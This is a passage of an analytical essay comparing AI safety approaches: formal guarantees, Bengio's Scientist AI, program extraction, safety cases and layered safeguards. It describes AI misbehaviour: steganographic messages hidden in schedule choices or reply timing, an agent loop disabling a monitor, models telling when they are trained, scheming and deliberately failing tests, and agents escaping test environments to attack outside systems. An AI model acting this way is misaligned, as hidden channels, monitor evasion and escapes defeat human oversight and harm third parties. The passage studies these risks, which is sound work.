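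Simple physical properties can also be hard to define. Hatfield-Dodds has bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody will produce a mechanical lock with a proof that it cannot be picked. To win, a challenger must design the lock and make at least three of them by the end of 2026, and the locks must then survive expert attempts during 2027. Before the terms were settled, people asked what "picking" means, and whether it would include using a purpose-built device that did no damage and worked in a way no locksmith had thought of. One participant said that defining the word was a large part of the problem, and suggested leaving the definition to the proof's author, with an arbiter to decide whether it was adequate.

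### Where the advocates give ground

Dickson gives misinformation as an example of a harm that nobody can model. A chatbot's developer cannot know whether a reply will end up in a private email or a political speech. A genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context, so even a proof that every statement was true would not guarantee that nobody would be misled.

Ammann does not contest this. She thinks guaranteed safe AI is a poor fit for problems that depend on what particular individuals will do, and for chatbots, because language is too open for anyone to specify safety in it. She thinks it suits areas that science understands well and where small errors don't quickly become large ones, such as power grids and supply chains. She wants to use it to contain systems that are too dangerous for people to deal with directly, possibly because they can exploit human psychology,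 and still get useful answers out of them. She does not claim that it would give an AI good goals.

A commenter asked Ammann how she would write a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Her post suggests a way to avoid the question by limiting how much the AI can communicate. Suppose 1,024 different schedules for the grid would all pass the safety check. The AI can convey 10 bits of information by choosing among them (2^10 is 1,024). Over a year of hourly schedules, that is 87,600 bits, or about 11,000 characters of text, which a clever system could use to pass on a hidden message, a technique called *steganography*. If the AI must also prove that its solution is the only one that meets the specification, it can only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit each time. For example, the specification could require the cheapest safe schedule, with a rule for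 breaking ties. The AI would then have to prove that no cheaper safe schedule exists, which can be much harder than proving that this one is safe. Another commenter noted that the time the AI takes to reply could also carry a message.

An AI under this restriction could schedule power stations, but it could not draft a letter or discuss a diagnosis. The commenter who had asked about psychology also asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but about powerful general AI when arguing that they matter. He concedes that different people often make these two arguments.

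Ammann's best reply is that narrow guarantees can reduce the larger danger indirectly. If verified software ran the power grid and the water supply, a hostile AI would have fewer ways to attack them, even if no one had proved anything about the AI. One commenter welcomed better software security but denied that it was an AI safety agenda. Others pointed out that developers need that security to stop foreign states from stealing their models. The benefit is real on either view, but it differs from the one in Tegmark and Omohundro's title. Such proofs make the world harder to attack but do not establish what a powerful AI will do with the access people give it.

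### What a missing assumption costs

Dickson wrote that advocates mostly expect proofs of a zero failure rate. Martinez Suñe, commenting on the essay, called this unfair because the specification can itself contain probabilities and the aim is a quantifiable failure rate. He is right about the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, though Tegmark and Omohundro did write of making violations physically impossible. But a quantified failure rate also comes from a world model, and Hatfield-Dodds argues that using one doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people did *threat modeling* directly, by listing what could go wrong and asking why each item would or wouldn't happen.

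Some arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose a verifier has proved that, according to the world model, a system has at most a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe during its working life. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the model omits something important, and that if it does, the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent. The total risk is then at most

0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001

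or about one in a thousand, which is a million times the proved figure. Nobody has measured the 1 percent or the 10 percent, but the lesson survives large changes to them. If the chance of an omission were only one in ten thousand, the total would still be ten thousand times the proved figure.

More generally, if *b* is the proved bound, *q* the chance that the model omits something important and *h* the chance of harm when it does, the risk is at most (1 − *q*)*b* + *qh*. In the example, nearly all of the risk comes from *qh*. Tightening the proved bound from one in a billion to one in a trillion would take great effort and reduce the total by less than a millionth. Loosening it to one in 100,000 would increase the total by only about 1 percent. Halving the chance of an omission would cut the total in half. Past a certain point, then, effort should shift from improving the proof to improving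 the model.

The proof may still greatly reduce the total risk, depending on how large the risks inside the model were without it. If they came to 5 percent, the proof reduces the total from about 5 percent to 0.1 percent, a fiftyfold improvement. If testing and other safeguards had already brought them down to 0.01 percent, the proof removes only about a tenth of the total.

An adversary raises the risk by searching for whatever the model omits. If the adversary is certain to find and exploit the omission, *h* rises to 1 and the total risk to one in a hundred. A monitor that catches nine out of ten such failures in time would reduce the original total to one in 10,000. Reusing models, which Dalrymple and colleagues count as a saving, also carries a less obvious risk. If a hundred grids rely on the same world model, one omission exposes all of them at once.

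Omissions happen even in careful mathematics. *Differential privacy* is a way to publish statistics about a group while revealing very little about any one member, usually by adding random noise to each answer. The proofs that it works treated the noise as a number with infinitely many decimal places. Computers round their numbers, and a researcher named Mironov found that the rounding could reveal the private data, because some rounded answers can arise from one true value and not from another. The theorem was correct, but its model left out rounding. Researchers have since fixed this with SampCert, which uses whole numbers for the noise. According to Lean, SampCert's proofs run to more than 12,000 lines, and Amazon uses it in a commercial data service. The episode supports both sides of the debate, because a valid proof gave no protection against a flaw outside its model, but a new proof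 could rule that flaw out for good once someone had found it.

A model's level of detail also determines what it omits. In 2024 a container ship lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. Omohundro cited the disaster in his discussion with Dickson's readers as a reason to want guaranteed protections. One reader asked how anybody could have proved that the ship would keep its power. A proof based on a circuit diagram would be easy but useless, because power sources in the diagram never fail, and a proof based on basic physics would be impossible.

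In reply to Hatfield-Dodds's charge that the model only moves the problem, Ammann argues that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and that hers states them openly. This is a good answer for assumptions that somebody has written down, such as the independence of the grid's two stations. But the grid's model didn't mention an operator overriding the controller or hackers falsifying the demand readings, so a reader would have to think of those unprompted. Finding such omissions is the task of threat modeling, and a world model gives people a place to record the results.

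Ammann expects AI to help by suggesting parts of a model and producing surprising examples that reveal gaps. Dickson agreed in 2024 that AI would get better at finding proofs, but he doubted that it would help much with modeling. He argued that experts have already spent millions of hours on physics and biology, that an AGI would be only one more expert, and that by the time a superintelligence could make the difference, it would be too late. But a hundred thousand AI experts working without rest could do that many hours of thinking in a few weeks. They would still have to wait for laboratory work, such as growing cells or scanning brains.

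### Undecidable in general, provable in particular

Some critics claim more than practical difficulty. In a 2021 paper, Alfonseca and colleagues argued that mathematics itself rules out any guarantee that a superintelligence will do no harm. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, explains the argument with a program much like this one:

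```
run(mystery_program)
cause_harm()
```

Assume that the mystery program is harmless on its own. The second line then does its harm if the mystery program finishes, and never runs if the mystery program runs forever. Anyone with a perfect safety checker for all programs could therefore use it to tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that. Such a method would let someone write a program that applied the method to its own code and then did the opposite of what the method predicted. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack, so it applies to safety however one defines it.

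The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program, but people can still prove things about a particular program, such as the few lines that moved money between bank accounts. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. A gatekeeper doesn't need to settle every case, because it can reject any program that arrives without a valid proof, including some safe ones, and leave the supplier to write a version that is easier to prove safe. Omohundro makes the same point about designing systems so that people can verify them.

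Alfonseca and colleagues foresaw this reply. They assumed that a superintelligence might run any program in the course of its work, so its safety would depend on the safety of arbitrary programs. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. They could, but developers have done the opposite, and today's coding agents routinely write and run new programs.

Even then, Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about whatever contains the programs. An operating system also runs arbitrary code, and researchers have verified the core of one, called seL4. When engineers configure it correctly, its proofs guarantee limits on which parts of memory any program can reach. The network equipment that Gekker and colleagues propose would work the same way, with a proven limit on uploads.

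It also has little bearing on the networks themselves. A language model computes each word in a fixed number of steps, so the calculation always finishes. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the weights are impossible to reason about simply because there are billions of them. Omohundro and Ammann largely agree, which is why both want proofs about what a network produces.

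## The case for systems that predict or compute but do not act

If nobody can reason about billions of weights, developers could build a different kind of system. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, wants one that predicts and explains but has no goals. Tegmark and colleagues have tried to replace trained networks with short programs that people can read and verify.

### A scientist without goals

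*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces the worst dangers of AI to agency, the ability to plan and act in pursuit of goals. Developers train models to imitate human writing, including the writing of people who lie and protect themselves, and then reward the models for getting results. Either step could give a model goals that nobody chose. Almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to stay switched on and gather resources, since both would help it achieve that goal.

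Their alternative is *Scientist AI*. One part proposes theories that explain the data, and another uses the theories to answer questions with probabilities. If a doctor asks whether a new drug will damage the liver, the system might answer "7 percent" and give its reasons, but it would have no goal of getting the drug to market or keeping it off. Bengio and his co-authors want scientists to use the system for research, including research on how to build smarter AI safely.

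Scientist AI is also meant to supervise AI agents. An agent would propose an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and a simple rule would block the action if the probability were too high. This gatekeeper would rely on estimates, whereas other proposals would require a proof.

### A bound on the probability of harm

Estimates can be wrong, so it would help to know how wrong they could be. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people, each with a different theory of the world. All the theories fit the evidence equally well, and one is correct, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could easily be wrong about an action. But if the most pessimistic member puts the chance of harm at 2 percent, the true chance is at most 2 percent, because the member with the correct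 theory can't have given a higher estimate.

Real theories are not equally plausible. In Bayesian statistics, each theory starts with a *prior* probability, which rises or falls depending on how well the theory predicts what happens. The result is its *posterior* probability. The bound comes from the most pessimistic theory that still has a large enough posterior:

P(H = 1 | Z, τ*, x) ≤ the largest P(H = 1 | Z, τᵢ, x) for any i in I(α)

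- H = 1 means that harm occurs.
- x is the present situation together with the proposed action.
- Z is everything the system has observed so far.
- τᵢ is theory number i, and τ* is the true theory, whose number is i*.
- P(H = 1 | Z, τᵢ, x) is the probability of harm according to theory i.
- I(α) is a shortlist of theories. To make it, rank all the theories by posterior. A theory gets on the list if its posterior is at least α times the total posterior of itself and every theory above it. The designer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1.

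P(i*) is the prior probability of the true theory, and δ is the risk of the bound ever failing that the designer will accept. If α is less than δ × P(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at all times and for all actions.

The proof limits how far misleading observations can lower the posterior of the true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, that posterior never falls below δ times its prior. This bound is greater than α, and the posteriors of any group of theories add up to at most 1, so the true theory stays on the shortlist. The most pessimistic theory on the list then predicts at least as much harm as the true one.

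In the imaginary power grid, the second schedule was safe if the two power stations fail independently, but not if one storm can hit both. Suppose the system considers only these two theories and gives each a prior of one half. After years of records, the independence theory has a posterior of 99.2 percent and the storm theory 0.8 percent. The chance of a blackout is one in 100 million under the independence theory and one in 10,000 under the storm theory. The weighted average is about 0.8 in a million, so a guardrail that used the average would approve the schedule under the grid's one-in-a-million limit. With α at 0.005, the storm theory is on the shortlist, so the bound is one in 10,000 and the guardrail rejects the schedule. This bound holds with a probability of at least 99 percent. If the designer raised α to 0.01, the storm theory would drop off the shortlist and the schedule would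 pass, but the guarantee would fall to 98 percent.

The engineers no longer have to decide in advance whether the stations fail independently, which improves on using a single world model. But someone still has to include a theory in which a storm can make several stations fail together. If hackers are falsifying the demand readings and no theory allows for this, P(i*) is zero, no α is small enough, and the guarantee no longer holds.

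The list of theories could include every theory that can be written as a computer program, but each would then need a tiny prior. If the true theory has a prior of one in a billion, a 99 percent guarantee requires an α below one in 100 billion. Such a long list will probably also contain some theory that predicts disaster whatever the agent does, so the guardrail would block nearly everything.

A small experiment showed this trade-off. An agent had up to 25 turns on ten simulated slot machines, but any payout above a certain size caused an explosion that ended the game. There were 1,024 theories about what made a machine pay well, all with equal priors, so a 95 percent guarantee would need an α below about 0.00005. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α close to 0 blocked almost every move, so the agent seldom set off an explosion but won little. When α was close to 1, it blocked few moves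 and explosions were common. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the plain average.

A system that learns about harm from records can also fail because it cannot tell "harm occurred" from "somebody recorded harm". Both theories fit the records equally well, but if an agent tampers with the records, the new data will favor the wrong one. Bengio and colleagues suggest counting tampering as harm. Until the first failure, a small enough α will very probably keep both theories on the list, so the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper. If that attempt gets through, the true theory may drop off the list.

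### Training the predictor

Nobody can calculate the posteriors exactly for realistic problems, so Bengio would train a neural network to approximate them. That network might develop goals of its own, which is the original worry again. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that the network is very unlikely to become dangerous in this way if developers prepare the data and design the training correctly.

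The data would separate facts from claims. If someone claims on a website that a tonic cures cancer, the dataset records only that the claim appeared there on a certain date. The network has to estimate the probability that the tonic works, as one possible explanation for the claim. It therefore learns to explain what people say rather than to imitate it.

The training would also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that it never rewards the network for what happens after people use its answers. Developers would score the network only against a fixed dataset and prior. It could learn to predict that a rumor will make a bank fail, but its score would not improve if its answer helped cause the failure.

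With unlimited computing power, such training should bring the network to the ideal posterior. The main theorem is about the imperfect networks that training produces before then, and it puts the probability of getting a dangerous one at no more than C × R. A network is dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, it would raise the probability of a specified harm above a set limit. If randomly initialized networks are grouped by how far their predictions are from the ideal, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous network would be at most one in a million.

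Nobody knows either number. The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. For example, suppose a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot must misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users before the harm occurs. If each mistake has a 1 percent chance and they are independent, the chance of all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. The paper gives this figure only for a sense of scale, and its theorem does not assume independence. The figure depends heavily on that assumption, though, and a network's mistakes often have a common cause. A network that wrongly treats flattery as harmless, for example, might make all 10,000 mistakes for that one reason, so the chance of all 10,000 could be closer to 1 percent.

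The argument for a small C is that nothing in the training pushes toward harm. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on C and does not prove one. According to the paper, experiments could show R to be large but could not, on their own, show it to be small. The theorem is only part of the safety case, and its guarantee depends on C and R, which nobody can calculate. The paper also excludes honest errors, deliberate misuse and the safety of agents that someone builds around the predictor.

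### What LawZero has produced

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. It began with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors including the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute (Campus Technology, *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*, 2025). Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab*, 2025), or until about the end of 2026. By August 2025 the total had passed $35 million, with a grant of undisclosed size from the Gates Foundation (Hemmadi, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*, 2025). In July 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero plans to use to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI (LawZero, 2026).

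LawZero has so far published mainly theory and some experiments on existing models. In one experiment, LawZero researchers switched off parts of language models' internal activity, or added random noise to it, while the models read a sentence. The models could identify which sentence had been disturbed, often with perfect accuracy. Some developers switch off parts of a model's activity in this way during training, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained, which would help a deceptive model.

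The Scientist AI design is incomplete. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, but gives no finished algorithm for it. Researchers still need to test how well the data preparation works and whether the network's caution is reliable.

### Turning networks into programs

Tegmark and Omohundro hoped to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as verified code. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, whose authors include Tegmark, built an automatic system called MIPS to do this for small networks. The networks read lists of numbers one item at a time and carry a memory from each item to the next. MIPS works as follows:

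1. It searches for the smallest network that performs a task with perfect accuracy on test data.
2. It simplifies the network's weights while trying to preserve its accuracy.
3. It looks for patterns in the memory. When a network added binary numbers, about 10,000 recorded memory states fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, which turned out to be the current digit of the answer and the carry.
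4. It tabulates how the memory and output change with each input, finds short formulas that fit the table, and writes them as a Python program.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. It succeeded, for example, at adding up the last few numbers in a list and simulating motion under gravity. It failed at finding the largest number so far, checking whether parentheses balance, and adding in bases 3 to 7. The researchers had already dropped every task that the networks could not learn perfectly, so these failures occurred in extracting programs from the networks. For comparison, they gave GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, examples of inputs and outputs and asked it for a program. It solved 30 tasks, and both methods failed on 19.

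The researchers wrote the Dafny proof for binary addition by hand and left automatic verification for later. Scaling up is a serious problem because MIPS tries every possible matching to interpret clusters as bits. There are 24 matchings for two bits, 40,320 for three, and about 21 trillion for four. Python programs can also be hard to read. Without the simplification step, the program for adding the last five numbers contained constants such as 483 and −187 with no obvious meaning.

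*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), which cites this work, is about attention, the mechanism language models use to combine information from different words. Even a good program for one such mechanism would be far from a verified replacement for a whole language model.

Extraction would be most valuable for tasks such as recognizing a pedestrian, but these tasks have no full specification to prove a program against. When an exact specification exists, AI can now often write the program and its proof directly, as it did for the zlib library, which makes extraction unnecessary.

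### When a loop turns a tool into an agent

Critics object that anybody could turn a pure predictor into an agent with a few lines of code:

```
repeat:
    list the possible actions
    for each action, ask the predictor:
        "If I do this, how likely am I to reach my goal?"
    do the action with the highest probability
```

When a predictor is placed in a loop that acts on its predictions, the whole system pursues a goal, even though the predictor has none. The system can also develop the dangerous behaviors that Bengio fears. If disabling a monitor would improve the chance of success, an honest predictor will report this, and the system will disable the monitor.

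LawZero researchers answer that agency is a matter of degree and depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances* (the ways a system can affect the world). Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have very little goal-directedness and very few affordances. If someone adds a loop that makes it an agent, the goal is written in code that people can audit, and the predictor can still block harmful actions. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees do not stop anyone from using the predictor in an agent, and leave the safety of such agents to future work.

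A system that only predicts is a good answer to the fear of hidden goals, but a much weaker one to the danger of a person who writes a reckless loop and leaves out the guardrail. Even with the guardrail, a loop that searches through many plans will tend to find harmful ones that the guardrail wrongly clears. If the predictor wrongly clears one harmful plan in a thousand and its mistakes are independent, an agent that submits a thousand different harmful plans has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem.

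Pure prediction can also involve a choice. Suppose that forecasting a 90 percent chance of a bank run would start one, and forecasting a 2 percent chance would prevent it. Either forecast would be reasonable once published, so whoever picks one decides what happens to the bank. The 2025 proposal was for the system to predict what would happen in an imagined world where it has no influence. In the 2026 version, code outside the predictor would still choose between forecasts, but by published rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm.

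The same objection applies to extracted programs, because a verified addition program can be part of an unsafe agent. However, the loop that runs the agent is also code. If its goal and surroundings are simple enough to specify, engineers could try to verify the whole system, which they could not do if it contained a neural network.

### Competing with agents

Customers may prefer an AI that does the work to one that predicts how the work would turn out, and the leading companies are building agents (a later section covers the commercial pressure). Bengio's main reply is that Scientist AI doesn't have to replace agents, because companies can use it as a guardrail if society builds agents despite the risks. He and his co-authors also argue that predictions are enough to design scientific experiments, so much of the benefit of AI in research would not require agents.

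LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) goes further and claims there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", because the training that makes the predictor accurate also makes deception unlikely. Even if this is right, a company deciding what to sell cares about more than accuracy. A guardrail costs money to run and will block some useful actions, as the slot machine experiment showed. The design also calls for training a network from scratch. The paper suggests adapting an existing language model as an experiment, which would be a cheaper way to find out whether the method improves safety and reasoning.

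A guardrail could still succeed commercially if it prevented enough expensive accidents, or if regulators or insurers required one. Extracted programs could be cheap to run and easy to certify, but their market is narrower because extraction works only for simple enough tasks. For many of those, a customer can already ask a language model to write the code.

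## The case for training, testing and layered safeguards

Most frontier developers train a model to behave well, test it for dangerous abilities, put several imperfect safeguards around it and fix problems that appear in use. They don't wait for proofs or limit themselves to systems that only predict. In their view, no better approach is possible for a general-purpose AI system. Researchers at Anthropic wrote in 2024 that mathematically guaranteeing such a system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a January 2025 essay by the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak on Windows on Theory, compares AI safety to computer security, which also has no single solution and needs many defenses at once.

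This approach has an answer to the complaint that nobody can define harm. Before developers train a language model to behave in any particular way, they train it on a vast amount of human writing, from which it learns roughly what people mean by "harmful" or "honest". Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* recalls that in 2019 leading researchers, including Bengio and Russell, were still debating whether AI could ever understand human values. The dominant method then was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, which taught it nothing about people.

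Barak would give models detailed written rules. When the rules don't cover a case, he wants a model to do what a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable. This approach doesn't require a formal definition of harm, but the model must follow the rules reliably, even when an adversary supplies part of its input. Barak says nobody knows how to achieve that yet.

Developers therefore add other safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes three that OpenAI combines. Alignment training makes harmful actions less likely, security measures limit what a system can reach, and monitoring helps staff notice trouble and respond. Suppose each safeguard misses one harmful action in ten. If they fail independently, only one in a thousand gets past all three. But if 2 percent of harmful actions have some feature that defeats all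 three, at least 2 percent get through, which is twenty times as many. The imaginary power grid had the same weakness when one storm could hit both stations, and an adversary would look for that kind of weakness.

Barak also thinks detecting misuse matters more than refusing it. Someone who wants a dangerous answer has to get past a refusal only once, but has to avoid detection on every attempt. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of raising an alarm, 50 attempts have a 99.5 percent chance of raising at least one, though an alarm helps only if somebody responds before the harm is done.

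The last part of the approach is learning from mistakes. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough, says developers can fail at alignment many times and recover. He thinks new models cost so much and improve so smoothly that none will suddenly overpower everyone else. Researchers also create misaligned models on purpose to find out which remedies work.

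This kind of testing is getting faster. Anthropic built an automated system that looks for ways around its filters against biological weapons, and compared it with outsiders who compete for rewards for doing the same. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days, while the contests had taken weeks or months. But attackers could build similar systems, and the result doesn't show how many weaknesses remain.

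Learning from failure can also take a long time. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but Barak notes that the industry took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometer about a hundredfold. He doesn't think AI developers have 50 years. An AI system can also go wrong in far more ways than an airliner.

### Why Dalrymple became more hopeful

In January 2026 David Dalrymple, lead author on the guaranteed safe AI paper, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. Transformer reports that the new figure assumes no further progress on alignment. He explained his thinking in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a 2026 dialogue with Vals, a pseudonymous board member of a French AI safety center.

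Dalrymple had become worried when an earlier version of AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, because the win showed that a system could be a formidable strategist without being wise. Language models changed his mind. They absorb human literature before anyone trains them to pursue goals, and he thinks this gives them a fairly good idea of what it means to be good. He claims that today's models, even if they have flaws, are probably in the right "basin", meaning that further reflection and self-improvement would tend to make them better, as a ball anywhere in a bowl rolls toward the bottom. He thinks developers who started with a random network and trained it using only rewards would have almost no chance of reaching that basin.

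Since 2024, developers have used models to produce better training data for the next models, and he believes this has improved the models' values as well as their abilities. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, whose training relied more on feedback from AI, seems to him much closer to being robustly good than OpenAI's o3, whose training relied more on rewards for answers that a computer can check.

His third reason is that he no longer expects regulation to stop dangerous AI from spreading. He supported international governance in 2023, but since then political interest has faded, openly released models have improved, and China has made progress in producing chips. He thinks a pause would have been better in 2023 and would be exceptionally dangerous now, because the world needs well-aligned AI to build defenses against misaligned AI.

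Dalrymple's plan still includes proof. He wants AI agents to rewrite all critical software with proofs that it is correct, and he values verification for catching the remaining errors and deceptions in systems he otherwise trusts to be aligned. In 2024 he had wanted powerful AI to act only through a verified gatekeeper.

Vals objected that many users report Opus 4.5 lying to them or misleading them, that unusual training data or an unfamiliar situation could push a model out of the basin, and that much of the evidence consists of impressions. Dalrymple replied that a model can be in the basin without having reached the bottom, and can understand goodness but fail to act on it when attacked. This answers the point about lying, but it makes his claim harder to test, because a model that misbehaves could still be in the basin. They left a fuller discussion of the evidence for another time.

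Dalrymple's risk figure also depends on a questionable idea of a good outcome. He believes that independent minds, even in different universes, would converge on similar values, and he doesn't want recognizably human systems to keep control of the far future. A commenter called the theory a promissory note and asked whether such values are compatible with human flourishing in the near term. Anyone who thinks permanently losing human control would be a disaster should put the risk above Dalrymple's figure, even if they agree with all his predictions.

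Leike says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because current models aren't really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger agrees that the crucial problem, overseeing systems smarter than people, is still ahead. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that early methods of using weaker AI to oversee stronger AI worked better than he expected, but he thinks many methods will fail once models are far beyond human ability. He has estimated that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7 percent. Dalrymple reached almost the same number while assuming no further progress, so neither estimate deserves much confidence.

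Dalrymple himself calls a remaining risk of 5 to 8 percent unacceptable. Russell, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper with him, thinks safe AI is possible but doesn't expect companies to build it without regulation. He says they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. A risk a million times smaller than 5 percent is one in 20 million, and nobody can show by testing alone that a catastrophe is that unlikely.

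### Claim, argument, evidence

A developer without a proof still has to decide when a model is safe enough, and a safety case sets out the reasons for that decision. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommended them to AI developers and regulators, noting that aviation also uses them.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that, it believes, cannot break into a well-defended company network on its own. A very short safety case might look like this:

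- **Claim:** The model cannot break into a well-defended company network without expert help.
- **Argument:** A real break-in takes all the skills needed for a simplified practice network, and more. A model that cannot break into the practice network therefore cannot break into a real one.
- **Evidence:** Specialists gave the model the best tools and instructions they could devise. It failed in all 60 attempts on the practice network.

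The evidence is statistical. A model that succeeded in 5 percent of attempts would still fail 60 times in a row about 5 percent of the time, so the developer can be fairly confident that the success rate on the practice network is below 5 percent. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million failures in a row.

The argument can also be wrong. The practice network may lack something that makes real networks easier to enter, such as an employee who gives away a password. Users may find better instructions than the specialists did. A capable enough model might fail the test on purpose, and researchers at Anthropic take this possibility seriously.

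A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its premises, but a safety case has to be judged by people and can be overturned by new evidence. A proof that a gatekeeper enforces its specification could serve as evidence in a safety case, but the case would still have to show that the specification and the world model are good enough.

Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2024 that the cleanest safety argument for existing models was probably that they lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe. This argument weakens as models improve. Help Net Security reported that by August 2026 OpenAI had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety policy. A developer in that position has to base its safety argument on the model's good behavior or the safeguards around it. Anthropic's researchers had sketched three such arguments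 for a future model that might try to sabotage its own tests, and concluded that none fully succeeded.

### Safety that starts before the tests

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. The paper examines the published research, sketches and templates behind the industry's approach, but not any developer's finished safety case.

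Their main criticism is that AI safety cases mostly start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because nobody found it doing anything bad. In aerospace, they write, an engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only one step in showing this. A proper case for an AI model would begin before training, with choices such as what data to use, and continue until the developer retired the model.

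Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the reasoning. One published template uses evidence to support the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the two. In the example above, this would mean going straight from 60 failures to the claim without asking whether the practice network resembles a real one. Another framework covers only catastrophes, defined as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask at what point a badly specified goal becomes a hazard under this definition, and who decides. Other industries have standards from which engineers can derive safety requirements, but frontier AI has few such standards.

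A safety case can also become what engineers call "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has already made. Greenblatt has criticized how safety cases affect people's thinking, and would prefer that developers focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risks from the start.

The remedy Feakins and colleagues propose is less convincing for extreme risks. Under British regulation, owners should reduce a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Feakins and colleagues suggest that this principle would let developers make decisions even when the possible harm seems infinite. But if the possible harm is human extinction, hardly any precaution costs grossly more than it is worth, so the principle gives little guidance about when to stop adding precautions.

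Structuring a safety case better doesn't supply missing evidence either. Feakins and colleagues cite a training method from OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research. In tests, it reduced "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. The developer could then accept the remaining scheming as "residual risk". If a single failure could be catastrophic, a rate of just under 1 percent would be far too high, and a good safety case would make this obvious.

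### When the safeguards failed

In 2026 AI agents from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic left their test environments and attacked outside computer systems. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a republished New York Times report, says Google, Meta and Anthropic did not know about this at the time. OpenAI had the most known incidents. Its agents attacked Hugging Face and tried to get into US government websites, among other targets, without being told to.

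This is the main evidence against the developers' approach. Training had not made the agents reliably respect limits, and the harm happened during testing, when developers hope to discover dangers safely. OpenAI concludes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the Hugging Face attack showed why it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. It adds that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research.

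Outsiders were harsher. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, said OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a lab that had grown very fast and cared more about beating competitors than about security. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a research nonprofit, blamed very bad security and sloppy training. He said the problem was in some sense specific to OpenAI, though he thought other developers were not much better.

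OpenAI's defenders could reasonably argue that the company depended too much on one safeguard and that the incidents support having more layers. But layers protect people only if developers build them. According to DT Next, two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees say that no new protections followed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes such concerns seriously and recognizes that it needs to move faster on security.

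The safeguards are also expensive. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Help Net Security reports that tighter security has caused significant costs and delays in research.

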